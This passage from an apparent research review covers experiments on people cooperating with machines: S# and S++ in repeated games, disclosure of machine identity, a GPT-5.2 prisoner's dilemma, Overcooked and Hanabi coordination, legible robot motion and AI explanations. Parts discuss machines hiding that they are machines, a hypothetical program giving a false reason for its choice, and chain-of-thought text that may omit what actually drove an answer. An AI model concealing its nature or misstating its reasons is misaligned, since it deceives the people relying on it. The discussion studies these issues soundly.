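S++ picks one of these and follows it for $m$ rounds. If $R$ is the average payoff it receives in that time, it then adjusts its aspiration level:

$$\alpha(t+m) = \lambda^m \alpha(t) + (1-\lambda^m)R.$$

The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the aspiration level change more slowly. S++ keeps its strategy if the payoff meets this level and tries others if it doesn't.

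As a made-up example, let $\lambda$ be 0.9 and $m$ be 2, so that $\lambda^m$ is 0.81, and let the aspiration level start at 3. For simplicity, suppose S++ has only four experts, whose targets are a larger share for S++ (4 points on average), mutual cooperation (3), taking turns at exploiting each other (2.5), and safety (1).

| Rounds | Aspiration level | Experts that qualify | What happens | Average payoff |
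|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3.00 | Larger share, mutual cooperation | S++ tries for the larger share, and its partner defects twice | 0.5 |
| 3–4 | 2.53 | Larger share, mutual cooperation | S++ tries mutual cooperation, and its partner defects twice | 0.5 |
| 5–6 | 2.14 | Larger share, mutual cooperation, taking turns | S++ tries taking turns, and its partner goes along | 2.5 |

The first adjustment lowers the level to $0.81 \times 3 + 0.19 \times 0.5$, or about 2.53, which is still slightly too high to include taking turns, which yields 2.5. After two more bad rounds, the level is low enough to include it. The partner then goes along, and the level rises to 2.21. Because taking turns yields more than that, S++ does not look for a better option, even though mutual cooperation would give both players 3. Bad treatment early in a match can therefore leave S++ in a second-best arrangement.

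### How S# listens and talks

S# adds messages to this procedure. Before each round, its partner can propose a plan, and S# looks for experts that fit the latest proposal. It then chooses from the smaller set

$$E(t) = \{e_j \in E_{\text{cong}}(t) : \rho_j(t) \ge \alpha(t)\},$$

where $E_{\text{cong}}(t)$ contains the experts whose plans match the proposal. If none of them can reach the aspiration level, S# ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would.

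Suppose in the example that the partner begins by proposing that both cooperate, and means it. Only one expert matches the proposal, and its potential of 3 meets the aspiration level of 3. S# chooses that expert, and both players earn 3 points per round from the first round instead of spending four rounds in conflict. If the partner had proposed taking turns, S# would have rejected the plan at first, because 2.5 is below the aspiration level.

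If S# always relied on its partner's proposals, the partner could easily exploit this procedure by repeatedly proposing cooperation and then defecting. S# therefore gives less weight to proposals from a partner who doesn't follow them.

The messages S# sends come from the expert it is following. Each expert has a small diagram of states, such as "waiting for the partner to accept" or "punishing". Events in the game move the expert between states, and these moves produce the messages. When S# uses a trigger strategy, it first proposes a plan and threatens to punish any departure from it. It praises a partner who keeps to the plan and complains about one who doesn't. If the partner has gained by departing, S# announces a punishment, gloats while carrying it out, then says it forgives the partner and repeats its offer. When a partner repeatedly ignores its proposals, S# stops talking, because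 people also show displeasure through silence and because announcing its plans could help the partner exploit it.

Most learning programs could not easily explain their strategies in words, because they store them as large sets of numbers. S#'s experts already correspond to ideas such as fairness and punishment, so its messages accurately describe what the program is doing, though the team wrote the words in advance. The same diagrams work in more complicated games, where S# describes its plans in general terms such as "Let's cooperate" and relies on its partner to infer the details.

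### What the studies with people found

In three studies, 220 people played 472 repeated games. The final study had 66 volunteers, who played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the Alternator Game, in which players do well by taking turns. The interface hid whether the partner was a person or S#. Some pairs could send messages from a list of 19, and others played without messages.

Exchanging messages doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Without messages, S# is the same as S++, so this comparison isolates the effect of the messages. They mainly helped pairs start cooperating sooner.

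The team found no significant difference in how participants rated S# and people on intelligence, clarity of intentions or usefulness of messages. It also found no significant difference in how often participants thought each was human, even though S# sent more threats and hostile remarks while people sent more praise.

Two copies of S# cooperated more than any pair that included a person. Even without messages, they did as well as people who could talk. Crandall and colleagues trace this to loyalty and honesty. Once a pair had cooperated for two rounds in a row, S# seldom stopped cooperating, because it has no reason to change an arrangement that meets its aspiration level. Many people did stop, and nearly always earned less by doing so. S# also usually carried out the plans it proposed, while many participants broke some of their promises.

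The team estimated that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, human pairs would have cooperated almost as often as pairs of S#. The estimate assumes that people's other choices would have stayed the same, but with more reliable partners they might also have made different proposals or taken more risks. It was calculated from past games and not tested in an experiment.

Another reason two copies of S# succeed together is that both have the same list of compromises. When one proposes a plan, the other probably has an expert that fits it, while a person may have some other arrangement in mind. S#'s score with people is therefore better evidence of its social skill than its score with itself.

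To find out which parts of the program mattered, the team also tested versions with a simpler set of experts. With this set, the average rank of S++ fell from 1.2 to 6.1. Exp3, a regret-minimising method, ranked 17.2 with the richer set and 20.9 with the simpler one. The richer set helped both programs, but the rule for choosing among experts made a bigger difference. These tests used only programs as partners. The experiments with people clearly isolate only the effect of the messages.

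### Whether half of the people lied

According to the announcement of S#, about half of the people lied at some point. The main text of the article is more cautious and reports that a "sizable portion" of participants broke some of their verbal commitments.

A player could break a commitment without having lied. Each player sent a message before seeing the other's, so Anna might propose that she go first while Ben proposed that he should. If Anna then gave way to Ben, her move would not match her announcement, although she never meant to deceive him. Someone might also sincerely promise to cooperate and change their mind several rounds later. To show that players lied, the team would have needed evidence of what the players intended when they sent their messages.

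The comparison with S# has a similar complication. S# bases its proposals on the plan it is about to follow, so it has no separate step in which it could decide to deceive. Its designers made it honest in this sense, but its loyalty results from the rule for choosing experts and from what happens in the game.

### How far the result for S# extends

Crandall and colleagues tested S# and its earlier version with people in only five two-player games. They chose games of different types, which makes the result more general than one from the prisoner's dilemma alone. The players also had perfect information, meaning that they could see everything about the game and earlier moves. S# needs this because it computes its compromises from both players' payoffs. A self-driving car on a motorway would lack such information, for example how much another driver values getting home five minutes earlier.

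The fixed list of messages made the task easier because S# never had to interpret an unfamiliar sentence and people had to use phrases designed for it. The shared phrases also make it less surprising that people could not tell S# from a person. With 66 participants, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there was none.

The Block Game used an earlier version of the program, S#-, which sent messages but did not respond to them. It still earned considerably more when playing with people if it could send them messages. Part of the benefit apparently came from telling people its plans. The team acknowledges the need for tests with more players, hidden information and payoffs that change from round to round.

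Participants in the final study also did not know when they were playing a machine. In real use, people may respond differently if the program's owner has to disclose that it is a machine.

### What happens when people know

In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a telephone assistant that said "um" and "ah" while booking restaurant tables. Critics objected that it misled the people it called, and some demanded that machines identify themselves. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) measured how much cooperation might be lost if machines did so in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*.

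Researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. About half played the algorithm S++, and the rest played another person. Within each group, some participants were told correctly whether their partner was a person or a machine, and others were told the opposite. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what participants were told about the partner.

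People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with S++ and 41 per cent with a person. The difference grew during the game, because cooperation between people declined while cooperation with S++ stayed about the same. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed that their partner was a machine, whether or not it was. S++ therefore lost its advantage over people when it was labelled as a machine, and matched them only late in the game, after cooperation between people had fallen.

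The label made no significant difference in the first round. From the second round, people cooperated less with a supposed machine than with a supposed person, even if both had made the same moves. This suggests that participants gave a machine less credit for cooperating.

S++ also adapted to this treatment. Its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fell over time with human partners. It fell further when they knew S++ was a program. Each defection lowers the average payoff and then the aspiration level, so people who defect out of distrust can make such a program less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

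Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried a simple remedy by telling another 190 people that their partner was a bot, but that the data suggested people did better if they treated it like a human. These participants behaved almost exactly as if they had not received the advice.

Some people might accept machines that hide their nature if this produced better results, but a machine can't ask a person for permission to hide without revealing that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people would have to agree on a general policy in advance. They compare this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, but note that a screen makes hiring fairer as well as more effective. A machine that hides its nature, however, may cooperate better but undermine people's dignity. Hiding is also harder to justify if something else can restore cooperation, such as letting people and S++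 talk, which this experiment did not do.

### Why people exploit a cooperative machine

A person can defect against a machine out of fear or greed. Fear should fade once the machine proves reliable, but greed may grow.

According to *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), experiments published by Karpus, Krüger and colleagues in 2021 found that people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human but cooperated with it less. They also felt less guilt about exploiting it. If people already expected the machine to cooperate, fear of being exploited does not explain why they cooperated with it less. A driver with this attitude would let in another person but cut in front of a driverless car, because the driver trusts the car to brake.

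People played these games only once, so the machine could not retaliate. In a repeated game, a program such as S++ can make exploitation unprofitable. But it still cannot make people feel guilty, and guilt may be what keeps them from exploiting others when they can't be punished.

It also matters who gets the machine's winnings. If nobody does, a participant who exploits the machine takes points that would otherwise be worthless to everyone. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reviewed more than 160 studies and found that researchers handled this very differently and gave participants different information about it. In some studies, a "token player" collects the machine's earnings, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*. The review's own experiment, with 1,198 participants, compared several arrangements, and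 the institute reports that people's willingness to cooperate depended strongly on which one was used.

This makes it hard to speak of a single "machine penalty", the usual name for people's lower cooperation with machines. Exploiting a program that earns nothing for anyone leaves no person worse off. But exploiting an autonomous car may delay a passenger who is late for work, and exploiting a purchasing agent may cost its owner money. Experiments in which the machine earns nothing for anyone may therefore exaggerate how badly people would treat such systems.

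### Partners that can hold a conversation

S# could only choose its messages from a list, but language models can discuss a game in ordinary sentences. In spring 2026, Anwar and Georgalos had 180 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and 54 play it with each other. Everyone knew whether their partner was a person or an AI.

Mutual cooperation paid 30 points each and mutual defection 17. A player who defected against a cooperator got 37 and left the other with nothing. Each participant played seven matches, and after every round a match had an 80 per cent chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average. By the calculation used earlier for patient players, cooperation is sustainable if that chance is at least

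$$\frac{37-30}{37-17} = 0.35.$$

Cooperation was therefore well within reach, but mutual defection was an equilibrium too.

| Partner | Opportunity to chat | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each match | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% |

A single conversation before the match provided nearly all the benefit. GPT-5.2 usually opened by cooperating and then did what it had said it would do, so there was seldom a dispute to resolve later. Anwar and Georgalos contrast this with the earlier experiment between people on which they based their design, where talking before every round raised cooperation further.

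In the experiment, people who could talk with their partner did not cooperate less with a machine than with another person. They cooperated 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2, although the difference was of borderline significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three matches. By contrast, in three 2025 studies cited in the paper, cooperation fell when people knew they were facing an AI.

Without chat, the results look much more like exploitation. GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in at least 98 per cent of matches, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for people. Cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of matches, and the person defected first in almost all of these.

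Greed is not a complete explanation, however, because exploiting GPT-5.2 usually earned less than cooperating with it. GPT-5.2 usually behaved like tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates throughout can expect 150 points in a five-round match. One who always defects gets 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the others, or 105 in all. At 8 pence a point, the difference is £3.60. People who expected GPT-5.2 to defect would have had a better reason to defect themselves, and a conversation could have corrected that belief. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask participants what they expected, so they can't distinguish distrust from a failed attempt at exploitation.

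Practical details also weaken the comparisons. The sessions without chat and those between people took place in Birmingham, while the other two groups played in Lancaster. The team considers the student populations similar, but a difference between the laboratories could have contributed to the effects of both chat and partner. It is unlikely to explain the 35-point gain from chat on its own, but the smaller difference between partners is less certain. People also had 120 seconds to talk with GPT-5.2 before each round and only 40 seconds with each other. Since no human pairs played without chat, the experiment cannot show whether people in the sessions without chat treated GPT-5.2 worse than they would have treated a person.

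Participants in 2026 may also have been more used to such partners than those who played S++ in the winter of 2017–18. *When Trust Collides* (2025), a small experiment with language models and rule-based programs as partners, recruited 30 people who already used language model applications, 23 of them almost every day. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues could not have recruited such a group when they ran their study. Familiarity and conversation could both reduce the penalty, and comparing the two periods does not show how much each contributed.

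### Promises, threats and unconditional trust

Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players said with what they did. Players who offered to cooperate if their partner did kept their word in 94 to 98 per cent of cases. But when a partner defected after being threatened with punishment, players carried out the threat only half the time.

Anwar and Georgalos present this as a finding about their human participants, but the figures combine messages from people with messages from GPT-5.2. The figure for threats comes from the sessions with chat before every round. In those sessions, the reported percentages imply that around 560 messages contained a threat, and people wrote only about 14 of them. The result is therefore mostly evidence that GPT-5.2 kept its promises and often failed to carry out its threats. It provides little evidence about whether people are honest with machines, and it doesn't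 establish how many participants lied to S#.

Estimates of the players' strategies suggest that people treated the two kinds of partner differently. When they could talk before every round, about 40 per cent of those who played another person behaved as if they used tit-for-tat, while none of those who played GPT-5.2 did. With GPT-5.2, the most common pattern was unconditional cooperation, also at 40 per cent, compared with 15 per cent between people. But tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same moves until someone defects, and only about one round in six with GPT-5.2 followed a defection, so few rounds could distinguish the two strategies. The estimates are therefore better evidence that people had few occasions to retaliate than that they would have kept cooperating after any defection.

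If some people do cooperate unconditionally with machines, their risk of being exploited depends on the machine. The risk was small with GPT-5.2, which rarely defected first. But S++ learned to exploit weak opponents among the 25 algorithms, and one of its experts quickly learns to defect every time against a partner who always cooperates.

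## Experiment: people and machines working towards a shared goal

People who defected against S++ or GPT-5.2 could hope to gain by it, but nobody can gain by defecting in a common-interest game, because all players receive the same payoff. Even so, a skilled program and a willing person often don't do well together, because a program that has practised only with copies of itself may have learned habits that no person shares.

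### Private conventions

Suppose two players want to get through one of two doors, and only one is unlocked. The first player knows which and flashes a red or a blue lamp. The second sees the lamp and tries a door. Both get 1 point if it opens and nothing if it doesn't.

Two codes work perfectly. Red can mean left and blue right, or the other way round. As in the earlier letter-matching game, players trained in separate runs may learn different codes. The table shows the results of pairing a first player from one run with a second player from another.

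| | Second player: red means left | Second player: red means right |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: red means left** | 1 | 0 |
| **First player: red means right** | 0 | 1 |

If both codes are equally likely, half of these pairs always succeed and half always fail, so the average is 0.5, which the second player could match by ignoring the lamp and guessing. A person paired with the wrong program might reverse the code after a failure or two, but a program will keep making the same mistake unless it has learned to adapt.

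Chess programs also train without people, yet they beat human players. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two small games to explain why this kind of training works better for competition than for cooperation. In the competitive game, the program chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the shared game, it chooses a move that could bring 8 points, but it gets only 1 when the person makes a mistake. The person's mistake helps the program when they are opponents but hurts both when they are partners, especially if the program was counting on perfect play.

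### Cooking with a stranger

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The five kitchens pose different problems, such as a narrow room where the cooks get in each other's way and a ring they can walk around in either direction.

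Some programs trained by self-play, others in a small population of programs, and a third kind with an imitation of a person. To make the imitation, the team recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a neural network to copy their moves. The imitation was crude and sometimes got stuck repeating the same useless action, so the team added a rule that made it move at random when this happened.

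Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each paired with one kind of program. Teams with the program that had practised with the imitation scored higher in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In some cases they outscored pairs of people.

The self-play programs kept to fixed habits. In the ring, they usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into anyone coming the other way until that person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the third program's advantage was smaller with real people than with an imitation person.

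The experiment did not settle whether the program had learned about people or had only encountered more situations because the imitation was more erratic than a self-play partner. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, because the programs trained in a population had the same faults as those trained by self-play. But they suggested that practice in many different kitchens might make self-play work better.

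### Training with a varied population

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that a program could learn to cook with people without any human data. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they first trained 32 programs separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the programs could settle on different conventions. They kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each, which gave them 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill.

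A new program then practised with all of them. If $S(\pi, p_j)$ is the average score of strategy $\pi$ with partner $p_j$, the program looks for the strategy that maximises

$$\frac{1}{96}\sum_{j=1}^{96} S(\pi, p_j).$$

The partners no longer learn at this stage, so the new program has to adapt to them. If all the programs had learned together, they could have ended up behaving in the same way.

The weaker partners turned out to be essential. The table shows average deliveries per game with two kinds of test partner.

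| Partners in training | With an imitation person | With an untrained program |
|---|---|---|
| 32 programs at three levels of skill | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| The same 32, fully trained only | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Training with four programs at three skill levels was enough for 8.4 deliveries with the imitation person, far more than training with 32 experts produced. Using 128 programs raised the result only to 10.8. Beginners move slowly and often stand still, which a program trained only with experts has rarely encountered.

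In the final test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing set of partners. Teams with the new program delivered more soup than teams with any of the alternatives, including a program trained with an imitation person. Participants also preferred the new program to each alternative, though their preference for it over the program trained on human data was only just statistically significant. Strouse and colleagues had also collected less human play for that program than Carroll and colleagues had used. The result is strong evidence that human data are unnecessary in this game, but it doesn't show that more or better data would be useless.

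### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

Communication is a minor part of Overcooked but central to Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to build five piles, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a perfect score of 25. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. The team starts with eight tokens and recovers one by discarding a card or completing a pile. The game ends early after three wrongly played cards.

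Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so good players use each one to convey more than its literal meaning. "This card is red" may also mean "play it now". Programs trained through self-play invent such meanings freely. Carroll and colleagues mention some that used a hint of red or yellow to show that the newest card was playable, which no person would guess. In tests for *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), teams of different learning programs scored barely above zero.

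*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to remove arbitrary codes. "Zero-shot" means that the partners have never practised together. The method uses a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In Hanabi, for example, swapping the colours does not affect the rules.

Let $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ be the team's average score when the players use strategies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. Self-play maximises this directly. Other-Play applies a random relabelling $\phi$ to one player's strategy and maximises the average,

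$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right].$$

In the game with the doors, $\phi$ either leaves the lamp colours alone or swaps them. A colour code scores 1 if the colours stay the same and 0 if they are swapped, so it averages 0.5. If the first player can also knock on the unlocked door, and the team loses 0.1 points for this, knocking earns 0.9 whether or not the colours are swapped. Other-Play therefore favours knocking, while self-play would still lead to a colour code, because that earns 1 in training.

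The Hanabi experiment compared 12 versions of each program, with different starting points and network designs. Some versions also had to predict whether the cards in their own hands were playable.

| Training | Score with its training partner | Score with a separately trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
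| Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four look equally good in the first column. Other-Play helped a lot, but card prediction alone helped slightly more, apparently because it encouraged programs to act on what they knew about the cards.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with the best Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program. The teams averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play, and ran out of lives in 45 and 85 per cent of games respectively. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. That figure is only a rough guide, since *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that online players often abandon games once they can no longer get a perfect score.

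Some private codes survive the relabelling. One Other-Play program used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works just as well after the colours trade places. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved that Other-Play can also leave a tie between incompatible solutions. In the example, a program could knock on the locked door to mean "try the other one". That also earns 0.9 under every relabelling, but it fails with a partner who opens the door where the knock came from. Treutlein's team could break such ties with an extra rule, but the programs would have to agree on an arbitrary choice in advance, which the method was supposed to avoid. People would expect a knock on the open door because of how they use knocks elsewhere, but the game's symmetries don't contain that information.

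### The partner people preferred

People may not want to play with a program again, even after a good score. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play program and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. None of the players knew which partner was which.

The scores did not differ significantly, yet participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. One participant scored 57 points over three games with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot, but still strongly preferred SmartBot. Another complained after a series of ignored hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

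Experienced players criticised Other-Play the most, while novices rated the two programs about the same. Experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that knowledge is less useful with a partner that ignores the usual conventions. The study had only 29 participants, most of them experienced, and tested only one program of each type, so it could not show that people dislike learned partners in general.

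A larger experiment suggests that they don't. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight programs with 241 people. Programs trained by off-belief learning received some of the best ratings. At its first level, such a program acts only on what the cards and hints establish, without looking for hidden meaning in its partner's moves. Each later level learns to play with the level before it. SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable ratings this time, so the clear preference in the smaller study may have depended on who took part.

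The team's score remained a poor guide to how people rated their partner. The correlation was 0.35, or 0.20 excluding a program that moved at random. The lower figure means that the score accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. People may have cared more about obvious blunders, as they gave lower ratings to programs that more often discarded a card they knew was playable. The researchers estimated that one more such discard per hundred moves would lower a program's rating by 9 points on a 35-point scale. But apart from the random program, none made this mistake in more than about 0.5 per cent of moves when playing with other programs, so the estimate goes well beyond the data.

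Siu and colleagues compare this with a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a mistake and later proved decisive. A baffling move doesn't harm a program's relationship with an opponent, but it can make a teammate trust the program less. Siu and colleagues suggest that programs should either avoid moves that look irrational or explain them in advance.

### New kitchens and new partners

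By 2026, researchers had written more than 700 papers on cooperation with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 2026). Almost all of these studies tested programs in the kitchen where the programs had trained. A household robot would have to cope with a new person and a new kitchen at once.

Another team had already tried what Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019. It trained a single self-play program in many computer-generated kitchens, which made the program work better with people. Zhang and colleagues found that this training did not get rid of private conventions. In a simpler task, where two players had to meet at one of two places, a program trained this way coped well with new meeting places but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it earned about half as much as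 the method Zhang's team proposed.

That method trains a population of partners across many kitchens, then trains another program with them in the same kitchens. The program also has to predict what the kitchen will look like after its next move. Since this depends partly on what the partner does, the program has to anticipate the partner to predict well. Removing this prediction task lowered its scores when it was paired with unfamiliar programs.

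Seventy-three participants played with six programs in two of the original kitchens. The new program scored highest, although it had never trained in those kitchens and four of its rivals had. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. In 100 other kitchens, tested only with programs, methods that had trained in a single kitchen failed, as might be expected. Their earlier scores were therefore poor predictors of how they would perform in other kitchens.

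Other recent studies also support adapting to a partner. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 people scored higher with a program that adapted to their strategy than with two earlier programs. The designers limited how fast the programs could act, so the advantage did not come from superhuman speed. But in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a study with 40 participants, teams with a person generally scored lower than teams of two programs.

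The 2019 finding that self-play produces private habits therefore still holds, even when the program has trained in many kitchens. However, the program does not need recordings of people to overcome these habits. Training with varied partners can replace the recordings in familiar kitchens, but for new kitchens the program must also train in varied surroundings.

### Language models as teammates

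A language model could solve the door problem by writing "left". It already shares many conventions with people because it learned from human text, but it still has to work out who should do what and when to leave a job to its partner.

*Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) tests how a language model and a person work towards a shared goal in a maze. Each controls a figure, and the team succeeds when either figure reaches the target in as few turns as possible. At every turn, the model either moves its own figure or gives the move to the person. Models that could reliably solve the maze alone almost always moved their own figure when the person had no advantage. When the person had a shorter route, these models handed over about 80 per cent of their first decisions. Command R, a weaker model, did not distinguish between the two situations.

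A model that asks for less help may therefore be dividing the work correctly, so how often it involves a person doesn't show whether it is a good teammate. The test is still fairly easy socially, because the map largely determines who should move and the model doesn't have to work out what its partner intends.

Researchers also use trials between models to choose partners for people. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026) describes a colour-matching game in which two copies of the model GLM-4.6 succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Because the partners were identical, the score has the same weakness as a self-play score. The researchers then had models play with people to find out whether the same behaviour appeared and whether people found it helpful. Other designers have adapted the kitchen, as in *DuoCook* (2026),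 a benchmark for visual planning and coordination.

### What a shared score leaves out

Researchers running these experiments can hide a partner's identity, vary the order of the games and give every team the same task, which lets them attribute differences in score or trust to the program. They are also getting better at measuring trust and similar impressions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used data from 409 people to develop questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems.

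The shared score removes most of what makes cooperation difficult between people with different interests. The two cooks have nothing to bargain over and cannot gain by betraying each other. Participants in Hanabi may doubt a partner's competence or understanding, but they have no reason to doubt its loyalty.

The partnerships are also short. Participants in the larger Hanabi experiment played four games with each program, and many Overcooked games last about a minute. A few minutes are enough for partners to divide up the work, but not to build up favours or grudges. In studies for *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), a platform for such experiments, pairs of people improved from one game to the next as they developed a shared strategy. Teams of a person and a program stayed at about the same level, although the people took on more of the deliveries.

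## Experiment: machines that explain what they do

Siu and colleagues suggested that Hanabi programs should explain baffling moves in advance, but "explain" can mean several things. Suppose a self-driving car stops in a narrow street to let a van out. Before it brakes, it could signal its plan to the driver behind. While it waits, it could give its reason, that the van's driver can't see past a parked lorry. If the driver behind hits the car anyway, the insurers will want an account of what it detected and when it braked.

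| Explanation | What it does for cooperation | The test it must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing a plan | Helps the partner choose a move that fits | The machine does what it announced, and the partner hears in time to respond |
| Giving the reason for an action | Helps the partner judge when to trust the machine | The reason really influenced the choice, and people who hear it rely on the machine more when it is right and less when it is wrong |
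| Accounting for an action afterwards | Helps both sides tell an accident from a betrayal and repair the damage | The account matches an independent record and leaves out nothing important |

A machine can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a purchasing program tells a supplier that it will choose standard X because X suits both companies, and then chooses X. The program did what it announced, but if it would have chosen X even if X suited the supplier badly, the reason it gave was false. A supplier who believed that reason would expect fairer treatment next time than the program will give.

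An explanation can also be true but useless. For example, a printout of every number in a neural network would contain the cause of its decision, but nobody could use it to judge whether to trust the network.

### Reading speech off the strategy, or writing it alongside

Crandall and colleagues set three requirements for a cooperative machine's messages. The messages must reflect what the machine actually does, people must be able to understand them, and the same mechanism must work in different games. S# meets the first requirement because the same strategy selects both its moves and its messages.

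The drawback is that designers have to build the program from parts that people have words for. The messages also describe only the strategy S# is following. S# can announce that it is punishing its partner, but its messages don't mention the aspiration level that led it to choose that strategy.

A language model needs no such preparation. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe this in two steps. The model $M$ reads a question $x$ and writes reasoning $c$, and then it chooses an answer $y$ on the basis of both:

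$$c \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad y \sim M(\cdot \mid x, c).$$

Because $y$ depends on $c$, the written reasoning can help cause the answer. But $y$ also depends directly on $x$, so a hint in the question can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning, even if the reasoning is fluent and sensible.

### Movement that reveals a goal

A robot can also reveal its plan by the way it moves. In 2013 the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion matches what people expect when they already know the robot's goal. Legible motion lets people who don't know the goal work it out early. A robot arm reaching for one of two cups moves predictably if it takes the straight path, but it may move more legibly if it first swings away from the other cup.

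To make this precise, suppose the arm started at $S$ and has reached $Q$ by a path that cost $C$. Let $V_G(Q)$ be the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to a possible goal $G$. An observer who expects efficient movement, and at first considers all goals equally likely, should judge that

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto \exp\left[V_G(S) - C - V_G(Q)\right].$$

The quantity in brackets is zero if the path so far was the most efficient way towards $G$, and negative if it was a detour. Goals that would make the movement wasteful therefore seem less likely. The legibility of a whole movement lasting time $T$ is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal $G^*$, with more weight on the early moments:

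$$\frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \text{path up to } t)\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}.$$

Suppose the cost is distance, the arm is at (0, 0) and the cups are at (−3, 4) and (3, 4), each 5 units away. The arm's goal is the right-hand cup. If it moves one unit straight towards that cup, it is 4 units from it and 4.82 from the other, and the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of about 69 per cent. If it instead moves one unit directly to the right, the distances are 4.47 and 5.66, and the probability rises to about 77 per cent. This makes the goal clearer but lengthens the whole path from 5 units to 5.47, an increase of 9 per cent.

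The calculation assumes that the observer knows about both cups and that the arm's movements aren't meant to mislead. The second assumption is reasonable for two cooks sharing a kitchen, who have no reason to mislead each other. It doesn't hold for a footballer who starts a run in one direction to send a defender the wrong way, or for a driver who edges forward at a junction to look more determined than they are.

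### Whether reasons improve decisions

Several experiments before 2020 found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI system gave reasons for its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in each of the recent ones, the system would have done better without the person. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the system, but the system alone was right 87 per cent of the time. An explanation could therefore have improved people's accuracy merely by persuading them to defer to the system.

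Bansal and colleagues therefore used a system that was about as accurate as people, so that each side could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 who passed a screening test took part in each version of the experiment. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. The system always showed its recommendation and how confident it was. In some versions it also gave an explanation, such as highlighting the words that most influenced it. For the reviews, the system was right 84 per cent of the time and participants needed to be right 90 per cent of the time to earn a bonus, so nobody could earn it by always agreeing with the system.

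On the beer reviews, people averaged 82 per cent alone and 89 per cent when they saw the system's recommendation and how confident it was. When they also saw which words supported the recommendation, they averaged 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve results on any of the three tasks.

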